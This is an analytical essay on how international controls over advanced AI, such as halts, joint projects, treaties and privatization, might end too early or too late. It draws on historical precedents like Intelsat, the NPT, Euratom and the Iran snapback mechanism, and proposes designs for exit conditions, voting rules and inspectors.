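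The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had long held that using software remotely is not an export. It also notes that a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both wanted a defined legal process for such decisions instead of letters to individual companies.

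Anthropic's promises to the government are voluntary, so the government's testers depend on the company's cooperation, as ITSO depended on Intelsat's. But Commerce can threaten to send another letter, and ITSO had no threat nearly as quick or as costly to Intelsat. These controls are also easy to reverse, which helped the government act fast. Only thirteen months before it restricted Fable 5, the same administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule on model weights.

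## What do AI proposals say about how control would end?

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill recommend early Intelsat as a model for developing AGI, but say they do not consider its later history in detail. They explain its privatization in a few lines and observe at the end that Intelsat has since "faded from significance". Their list of open questions covers membership, votes, shared benefits, enforcement and the spread of dangerous technology, but not how an AGI project might end.

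The omission does little harm to their main claims that states can set up a joint project for a valuable strategic technology, and that the United States and its allies can both gain more from one than from the US acting alone. Those claims rest on Intelsat's early years. Intelsat covered the whole world within five years of being founded and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. If an AGI project had to last only that long, Intelsat would be an encouraging example.

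But Hadshar and MacAskill also write that international governance of AGI might matter for an extremely long time, and Intelsat's later history is more informative than its founding about whether such governance would last. Members joined partly for a return on their investment, which made Intelsat easier to finance but also gave them a stake they could sell. Hadshar and MacAskill's report therefore makes a reasonable case for founding a project like Intelsat, but not for relying on one through a long period of danger.

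### An interim treaty with a majority owner

MacAskill's draft treaty of January 2026, also for Forethought, is an interim arrangement, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would have to make definitive arrangements by 2045 or five years after AGI was developed, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived.

The five-year deadline runs from the arrival of AGI, whether or not anyone can reliably control it by then. Five years would have been enough for Intelsat, whose members opened talks on their definitive agreements in February 1969 and brought them into force four years later. But MacAskill thinks superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, so the AI project's members might still be negotiating after they had made the most important decisions. The draft also doesn't say what would happen if they missed the deadline.

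The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and the other eight founding members would hold 15% between them. The US could make ordinary decisions alone. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes. No amendment could pass without the US, and the US would need the support of almost all the other founders or some of the later members to pass one.

Despite that safeguard, the US might be able to amend the treaty by itself. Companies could buy part of the remaining equity but could not vote. If they bought all of the 23% on offer to new investors, and members counted only voting shares, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass an amendment. MacAskill's accompanying proposal would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

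The draft has no withdrawal clause. MacAskill relies instead on physical obstacles to an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centers. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The US might still be able to disable the switches on its own territory.

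None of these obstacles would prevent a sale that the founders wanted. Under the draft, transferring the project's intellectual property, and the right to commercialize it, to a private company is a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes. The project could therefore be privatized without amending the treaty, and its private shareholders might well press for that. An American takeover would be more dangerous, but the project seems more likely to end as Intelsat did, with a sale to investors.

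### A halt of unlimited duration

MIRI's plan would halt the development of superintelligence instead of sharing it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, somewhat less than several leading models of 2025 used. The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades.

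They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

Governments could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer to plan for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could still end it early.

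These conditions track the danger more closely than MacAskill's deadline does, but an executive council would largely be responsible for judging whether the world had met them. At first, the council's only members would be the US and China. A small council can adapt the rules quickly, but these two countries would also have the most to gain from resuming development.

Even a halt that nobody formally relaxed could weaken over time. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit would produce what a run with 243 times as much computing power produces today. The limit would stay in force but lapse in practice, because technical progress would allow increasingly dangerous systems to be trained within it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also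 restrict research, though reluctantly.

An earlier version of the plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has detailed terms for leaving. A state could withdraw on the same grounds as under the ABM Treaty, but with twelve months' notice. In that time it would have to give up or disable its chipmaking equipment and any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). If it later seemed to be building superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or even bomb its facilities.

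A small country would gain little by leaving on these terms. But the United States or China could keep its chips and refuse to cooperate, and the other countries would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. The halt is therefore most vulnerable to the departure of a leading state, as the ABM Treaty was.

The amendment rules create a second weakness. Any member could block an amendment to the treaty, but a majority of a 15-member executive council could change the numerical limits on training. Ten members would make a quorum, so as few as six votes could be enough. The council could relax the halt gradually as safety improved, but a few governments could also make the treaty largely ineffective without amending it. A very large increase in the limits might count as a change of purpose, which would need every member's consent.

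### Does the halt have an exit plan?

Some critics say MIRI's plan has no real way to end its halt. Their main objection is that a ban on AI research would also slow the safety research that could justify ending the halt. They would keep building stronger systems for as long as people could control them, and use those systems to help with safety research. Many of these critics prefer the approach in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the deal to arms control and says it would slow the race while still advancing research on aligning and controlling AI.

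Defenders of the halt reply that it would create a governing body with the power to change the rules. That body could let developers proceed once they could produce credible safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). The defenders think more specific conditions written today would be guesses by people who know less than the eventual decision-makers. The critics answer that a body that approves development case by case would in effect be carrying out Plan A.

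The reply shows that the halt could legally end, but it doesn't show that anyone would learn enough during the halt to end it safely. Even with the power to change the rules, governments may not agree on how to use it. Euratom's Council could confirm or replace its supply rules from 1964 onward, but it did neither for decades.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI can be capable enough to do the hardest safety research and still be safe to use. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because they expect that early AGIs may not be able to solve these problems quickly and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. On this view, stronger systems offer little help in ending the halt. But if the view is wrong, banning those systems could prolong the danger for years.

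Like MIRI's halt, Plan A could end early if a leading state defected. It relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centers if the other breaks the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this threat may not be credible. If the United States broke the deal, China could carry out the threat, and both countries would lose their data centers, or it could join the race, and both would keep them. Carrying out the threat would be enormously expensive and might not stop the United States, which could first copy its model weights and algorithms elsewhere.

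### What would a good exit condition look like?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this question in the most detail. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and asks when they should raise the cap. In this scenario, a few countries outside the agreement could still become competitors. No member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

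Finke first surveyed eight earlier arrangements on arms and the environment. None of them contains a test for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose. Their exit rules are mostly about states that want to leave early, and the results vary:

- **Arms limits with a fixed term:** Russia and the United States extended New START once, by five years, before it expired.
- **The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922:** After about 14 years, any member could end it for everyone on two years' notice, and Japan did.
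- **The Non-Proliferation Treaty:** North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but many members do not recognize it.
- **The Paris climate agreement:** The United States left, rejoined and then gave notice again.
- **The ozone treaties:** No member has left.

Finke then sets out four properties that a good exit condition should have. Accuracy, the most important, means that it tracks the real danger even when companies try to meet it on paper or opponents of AI try to stop anyone from meeting it. The next is sovereignty, because states that cannot leave legally may simply break the agreement. The other two are verifiability, which means that everyone can tell when the condition has been met, and precedent. Finke grades seven options against them:

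| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
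| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty without exit terms can still end it if they all consent. But a single state generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. This rule would presumably apply to MacAskill's draft.

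The medium grade for accuracy seems too high for an absence of incidents. Finke admits that a quiet period under the restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Sri Lanka mistook such a period for lasting safety when it stopped spraying against malaria. Opponents of AI could also stage incidents to keep the restrictions in place.

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It gets the best grade for accuracy, but even a demanding test can make a system look safer than it is. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

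Asking a council of experts to judge the overall risk would avoid relying on a single test. But governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or weigh unemployment against extinction differently, and would then be reluctant to let it decide for them.

Finke recommends waiting to set the conditions for relaxing limits on AI. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a precedent. It committed states mainly to research, and they agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions. A new organization would have five years to propose conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

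A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had obtained enough chips to catch up. If no such outsider existed, Finke would not recommend any withdrawal clause. A short notice period also makes it easier to leave for bad reasons, since the other members would have only four months to respond, compared with twelve in the draft linked to MIRI.

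The strength of this plan is that a particular organization has to write the exit conditions by a particular date. Its weakness is that the limits would end if the talks failed, whereas the old rules stayed in force when Euratom's Council missed its deadline in 1964. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of members could be enough, which would help unless that government belonged to the group.

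If the danger had a 5% chance of ending each year, as in the earlier invented example, the chance of it ending within seven years would be only about 30%. The main threat to this plan is therefore that the agreement expires while the danger remains, as happened with New START. Companies could also stockpile chips before the agreement ends, which is Finke's own objection to a simple time limit.

### Starting from private ownership

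*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI in private hands from the start, which would avoid a later privatization. One or more companies would develop it under government regulation, and investors and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this model.

Bostrom's model has no end date. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which people may have to rethink governance altogether, perhaps with superintelligent advisers. Governments could change their regulations in the usual way. A foreign government that wanted to leave could sell its shares without taking money or chips from the company. That is an advantage over Inmarsat, where members who would not pay for new services slowed the whole organization.

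Bostrom worries most that the host government might seize the company, because its enormous profits and few employees would make it a tempting target. The protections he suggests include public pledges not to nationalize it, data centers in several countries, and kill switches that foreign governments could use jointly. Political and business elites who owned shares would also lose money if the government took the company. Bostrom argues that this arrangement could reassure other countries more than a purely intergovernmental body like Intelsat would.

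A government takeover of the company would end private control and give the state power over AI. The greater concern for safety is the regulation that Bostrom leaves to governments, including the power to stop companies from developing more advanced models. Shareholders who would resist a seizure would also have reason to resist a long and expensive halt, and some of them would be the politicians responsible for ordering it. Governments could then stop regulating in practice without repealing any laws. Lawmakers have previously loosened the rules governing a boom in which they had invested, as in Britain in 1825.

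Bostrom sees an advantage in giving the company and the government each something like a veto. That would help if either wanted to be cautious, but both might expect to profit from going ahead.

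## How could control be built to end neither too early nor too late?

Any rule that makes control of AI harder to end will protect that control from impatient governments, but will also keep it in place if it turns out to be a mistake. Treaties raise a similar problem. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, explains that when states can leave a treaty easily, some leave as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and the others, expecting this, put less effort into it. When leaving is very hard, some states refuse to join, and others break the rules once keeping them becomes too burdensome.

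### Should control have an end date?

The typical international agreement has a limited term, according to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016), which examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than 80% of the economic agreements had one, as did just over half of the environmental ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found that states choose limited terms more often when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out and dislike risk. AI is very hard to predict, so governments will probably want a limited term for AI controls too.

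The problem with a fixed term is that control ends if its members do nothing, as New START did in February 2026. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) reports that nobody was negotiating a replacement by July.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, postponed the decision on how long it would last. Twenty-five years after it took effect, its members had to choose by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and they did not have the option of ending it immediately.

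The conference met in 1995 and received three proposals (United Nations, 1995). Canada proposed an indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later, making 111 of the treaty's 178 members. Mexico also wanted an indefinite extension but attached further measures. Indonesia and 13 other states wanted renewable 25-year periods, with a new decision at the end of each.

The conference avoided a vote because its president, Jayantha Dhanapala, thought a public split would weaken the treaty even if the majority won, according to Dhanapala and Rydell (2005) in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*. Many countries without nuclear weapons feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep theirs forever. They accepted permanence as part of a package that included stronger reviews every five years, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East. In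 *The NPT in 1995*, Kimball and Rydell (2020) report that a Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". The final text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), noted that a majority supported indefinite extension. But only the extension was legally binding, while the review process and the disarmament goals were political promises.

The treaty has been better at lasting than at holding the nuclear powers to account. In May 2026, its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty stayed in force each time. If the members had chosen 25-year periods, they would next have decided whether to renew it in about 2020, between the failed conferences of 2015 and 2022. They might well have renewed it anyway,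 since most still support it. But by giving up a recurring decision, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up one of their best ways to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

A permanent AI treaty with regular reviews would not expire by accident, but the reviews would need consequences. For example, if the states with the strongest models failed to share the benefits as promised, the other members could automatically gain votes. Those members would then have a reason to declare every review a failure, so an independent body would have to judge whether the promises had been kept.

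The default outcome matters as much as the number of votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five governments review a control every few years. Each independently has a 10% chance of wanting to end the control while the danger lasts, and a 90% chance once it has passed.

| Rule | Chance of ending at one review while the danger lasts | Chance of ending at one review after it has passed |
|---|---|---|
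| Ends unless all five vote to renew | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Continues unless three vote to end it | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Continues unless all five vote to end it | 0.001% | 59% |

If renewal requires all five votes, the control has an 88% chance of ending by the fourth review even though the danger remains. Majority voting does well in this example because each government is usually right and makes its mistakes independently of the others. Real governments hear the same news and the same lobbyists, so they would often be wrong together.

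### How hard should it be to leave or change the rules?

Helfer found 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They came from only 191 of 5,416 treaties, an average of eight each. Some were orderly moves to a newer treaty on the same subject. Others were a form of bargaining, as when the United States left the International Labour Organization to press other members to change their behavior, and later rejoined. A leading state could likewise threaten to leave an AI treaty to get looser limits.

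Still, a treaty with no way out would be unusual. Koremenos's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) reports that 70% of the sampled agreements let members withdraw and 19% let them temporarily suspend some obligations. Only about 6% have neither provision and run indefinitely.

Treaties usually require six or twelve months' notice of withdrawal, and the notice period tends to be longer where members have more to gain from cheating. Some treaties continue to apply after a state has left. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years, and a state that withdraws from the Geneva Conventions during a war remains bound by them until the war ends. An AI treaty could similarly require that, for ten years after leaving, a state accept inspections of any chips it acquired as a member. This might discourage the most important states from joining, and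 would be hard to enforce against them if they left.

Voting thresholds should cover members' actions as well as changes to the treaty's text. Intelsat transferred its satellites three years before the amendments that authorized this took effect. Urenco's governments are better protected against a sale, which a committee of all three must approve by consensus, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. But their treaties give them no legal power to stop the United Kingdom from building a separate enrichment plant for military use, the International Panel on Fissile Materials notes. An AI treaty would therefore need to list the decisions subject to its thresholds, such as selling the project, releasing model weights, raising the limits on training and putting a model to military use. Each added veto could also lead to a deadlock like Euratom's.

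An escape clause lets a member suspend a rule for a time without leaving the agreement. A government might use one to train a larger model than the rules allow during an epidemic. Members of the main postwar trade agreement used its escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994 to protect industries from imports. In theory, having to compensate trading partners would discourage abuse, but compensation became rare. Governments increasingly had to show that they met specific conditions, and other members could challenge their claims before a tribunal, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. With AI, the challenge would have to come before the training run, because a tribunal cannot bring an escaped model back under control. Waiting for a ruling would delay a government in an emergency, when it most wanted to use the clause.

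### Can governments relax control and then restore it?

Governments could lift controls on AI cautiously by starting with the steps that are easiest to reverse. They could first let selected organizations use a powerful model through its owner's servers, then let everyone do so. Later they could let other developers train models of similar ability. Publishing the weights would come last, because nobody can take them back. Before each new stage, overseers would test whether the underlying danger had changed. This approach would delay benefits and favor whoever got access first, but a mistake at an early stage would do much less harm.

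Such a plan needs a right to restore control that opponents cannot easily block. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had one, known as snapback, which Mishra (2025) describes in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. If a participant reported a serious breach, the United Nations Security Council had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Unless it passed, the old sanctions returned automatically. A veto normally stops the Council from acting, but here any permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions.

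France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief, which required nine votes, so the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China opposed this but could not prevent it.

But they could prevent the Council from monitoring the sanctions. A panel of experts was supposed to report violations, but the Council had to appoint its members by consensus and never did (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The sanctions remain in force, but the Council has lost what an American diplomat called its main source of impartial reporting on violations (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

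Using the mechanism also had side effects. Iran moved to suspend an agreement with international nuclear inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that by August 2026 the dispute had for eight months kept the Council's members from agreeing on who should lead its committees.

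The deadline may have made things worse, because a right that is about to expire gives its holders a reason to use it early. Russia insists that the resolution containing snapback expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The Europeans triggered snapback 51 days before that date, and had offered to extend it if Iran resumed talks and cooperated with inspectors. They also had other reasons to trigger it, including Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium. To avoid that pressure, a right to restore AI controls should last as long as the danger might return, although companies would find it harder to invest if two or three governments could reimpose restrictions at any time.

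### What does an overseer need?

An overseer needs money that the company it oversees cannot withhold. The contrast between ITSO and IMSO suggests that governments should set the overseer's budget and collect it from companies through a fixed formula. For AI, they could charge every large data center a levy based on its computing power. The overseer should also have a reserve that refills automatically after a legal dispute. Guaranteed money can encourage waste, so outside auditors should check the spending and the overseer should return any surplus, as IMSO does.

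Information should also arrive without anyone having to ask for it. Data centers could report their use of chips automatically, and companies could be required to report serious incidents within a day. International monitoring of dangerous technology is already common. In Koremenos's sample, 63% of disarmament agreements formally gave intergovernmental organizations a role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Inspectors with access to AI companies could leak or steal the companies' secrets, including model weights. To reduce that risk, they could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises without taking copies.

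The Iran panel shows that a right to information is of little use if nobody can appoint the people who would use it. An AI treaty could keep inspectors in their posts until members agreed on successors, or fill empty posts by lot from a list approved in advance. Either rule might sometimes leave a poor inspector in place, but otherwise one government could stop inspections by blocking appointments, without leaving the treaty.

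### What should governments keep after a sale?

Governments that privatize a technology can keep assets that would help them take it back. Landsat's recovery depended on satellites the government still owned and on NASA's engineers. For AI, the equivalent would be a recent copy of the model, enough chips to run it and people who understand it. Keeping all three up to date would be expensive, since a government would be paying for capacity it hoped never to use. Storing another copy of the model would also increase the risk of theft.

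A special share is cheaper and could let a public body block the release of model weights, a move to another country or a sale to a dangerous buyer. Buyers would pay less for a company with such restrictions, and politicians could misuse the veto to protect friends or local jobs. Listing the permitted grounds for a veto would limit such misuse.

ITSO's experience in Intelsat's bankruptcy suggests attaching public duties to a license the company needs, in addition to any contract. Every later owner would then have to accept the duties before it could run the models. This can also work across borders. According to Urenco, the governments signed a treaty in 1992 to apply the same conditions in the United States before it built a plant there. But an insolvent company might stop paying its guards even if its license requires them, so the overseer would need the legal power and enough money to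 take custody of the weights within days.

Governments should not give security work to a company that loses money by doing it well, as USEC did when it bought Russian uranium. An AI company loses revenue whenever it turns away a suspicious customer or delays a model for further tests. Governments could do such work themselves or pay a separate organization to do it, and keep a second organization ready to take over. This would require public money, and outsiders might understand the models less well than the company's staff. The company could still run its own tests, as long as somebody else made the final decision.

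### The case against lasting control

The strongest reason to let control end is that control gives somebody power. An agency that decides who may build advanced AI could use that decision to favor allies or silence critics, and it could always cite the danger as a reason to continue. Human rights treaties that let governments suspend certain rights during emergencies provide some evidence of this. Helfer concludes that the clauses allowing suspension seem to "matter least where they are needed most". According to studies that Helfer reviews, stable democracies with strong courts usually explain what they have suspended and for how long, while governments that face weaker courts and voters tend to give no such information and to keep the suspensions going for years.

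Control can also protect incompetence. Competitors found and served customers that Intelsat's part-owners had tried to reserve for it, and prices fell. Amazon's researchers, not the US government, discovered the weakness in Anthropic's safeguards in 2026. If a single project did all frontier research, fewer outsiders could notice its mistakes, and its staff would have an incentive to believe that only they could be trusted with the technology.

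When to end a control also depends on the benefits it delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending a control today carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and that another year of safety research would cut this to 1.8%. Waiting is then worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be more than 500 times as bad as losing a year of benefits. Most people would consider extinction far worse than that, but they might not say the same of a serious accident.

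If the control itself had a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny that is just as bad, the net gain from waiting would halve and the threshold would rise to 1,000 times. At 0.2%, waiting would not reduce the total risk. If safety research had stalled, waiting would only postpone the same danger while adding the danger of tyranny. Supporters of a long halt therefore have to show that the time is being used well.

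By this standard, it was right to undo some of the older controls, because the original reasons for them no longer applied. Cables and private satellites could do Intelsat's work, and the uranium glut made Euratom's central buying unnecessary.

These objections suggest that AI controls should be narrow, but not that they should be weak. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous systems and leave ordinary uses alone. They could also set different rules for how each power ends. A ban on building certain systems could continue until governments voted to lift it, because it applies to everyone. A government's special right to use the strongest models could expire every year unless its legislature renewed it. Governments would then be less likely to drop the ban or keep the privilege by accident. However, a hostile legislature could abuse the annual vote, and officials might need those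 models to enforce the ban.

### One imagined project under strain

Imagine that five countries run a joint AI project with a million chips, of which the largest member, the leading state, hosts 600,000. The treaty has these terms:

- It has no end date, but every three years three of the five members can vote to lift one restriction.
- Selling the project or publishing its weights takes all five votes.
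- Any two members can restore a lifted restriction for 90 days while a panel examines the evidence.
- A separate inspectorate costs $100 million a year, paid through a levy on chips at every site, and has $200 million in reserve.
- Customers can use the models only through the project's servers.
- A member must give a year's notice before it leaves.

If the leading state leaves, the inspectorate loses 60% of its income, or $60 million a year, but its reserve covers the gap for more than three years. The other members still have 400,000 chips and their own copies of the weights, so the project can continue.

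The notice period helps less than it seems to. Suppose the project's best model took 100 days to train on all million chips, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year. When the notice expires, the leading state could train an equal model from scratch on its own 600,000 chips in about 56 days. The other members would therefore have roughly fourteen months to negotiate, strengthen their defenses or restrict chip exports, and less if the leading state secretly starts training early. No term in the treaty can force that state to stay or to keep letting inspectors in.

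**The members sell.** In the seventh year, all five governments agree to sell the project to investors. The unanimity rule doesn't block the sale, because no member objects. The levy still applies to the chips, whoever owns them, and the inspectorate keeps its income and its access to data. If the sale law also ties the public duties to an operating license, those duties survive a later bankruptcy or change of owner.

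The weak point is now the governments' own financial interest in the company, since they collect taxes from it and their citizens' pension funds may own its shares. If each government can change the license by ordinary law, the company needs to persuade only the one where it does most of its work. Putting the main license conditions in the treaty would make the company's task harder, because changing them would take three votes, though it would presumably lobby all five governments.

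**No serious incident occurs for ten years.** Each member's chance of wanting to lift a restriction rises from 10% to 40%, although the danger is unchanged. The chance that at least three vote to lift it at a given review rises from 0.9% to 32%, so majority voting is no longer a reliable safeguard.

Lifting one restriction at a time limits the damage from lifting one too early. If members open a model to more customers and it proves dangerous, any two of them can withdraw that access within hours. But this depends on inspectors who still look for trouble after a decade of finding none. Regular exercises and public reports of near misses would help keep them alert. The right to restore control would also be useless if a company outside the project published a similar model in the meantime.

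The unanimity rule still protects the weights while they are dangerous, because there is only a 1% chance that all five members would vote to publish them at a given review. But it also delays publication once the danger has passed. If each member then has a 90% chance of voting to publish, all five agree at only 59% of reviews, so the weights are published on average about two years after the first review at which it would have been safe.
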